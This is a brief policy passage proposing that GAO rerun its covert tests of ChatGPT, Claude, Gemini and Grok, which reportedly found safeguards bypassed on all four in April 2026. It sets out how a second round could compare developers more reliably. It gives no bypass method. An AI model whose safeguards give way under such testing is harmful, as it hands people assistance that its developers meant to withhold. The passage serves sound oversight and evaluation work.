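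GAO's covert tests could serve as a baseline. UA.News' *US finds safeguards bypassed on four AI platforms* dates them to April 2026, just before the new agreements. They covered two products from early signers (ChatGPT and Claude) and two from late signers (Gemini and Grok). GAO has not published which product gave which answers, but its staff know. They could repeat the tests in spring 2027 and report an average for each pair to protect individual companies.

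The first round alone had too little data for this comparison. Each product faced only one scenario, and MeriTalk reported that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare platforms. The comparison would also need the exact times from GAO's notes, because "within 12 hours" is only an upper limit. A second round should run both scenarios several times on every product. If GAO could still get the April versions from the developers, it could also rerun those with the same staff, which would make the two rounds comparable.
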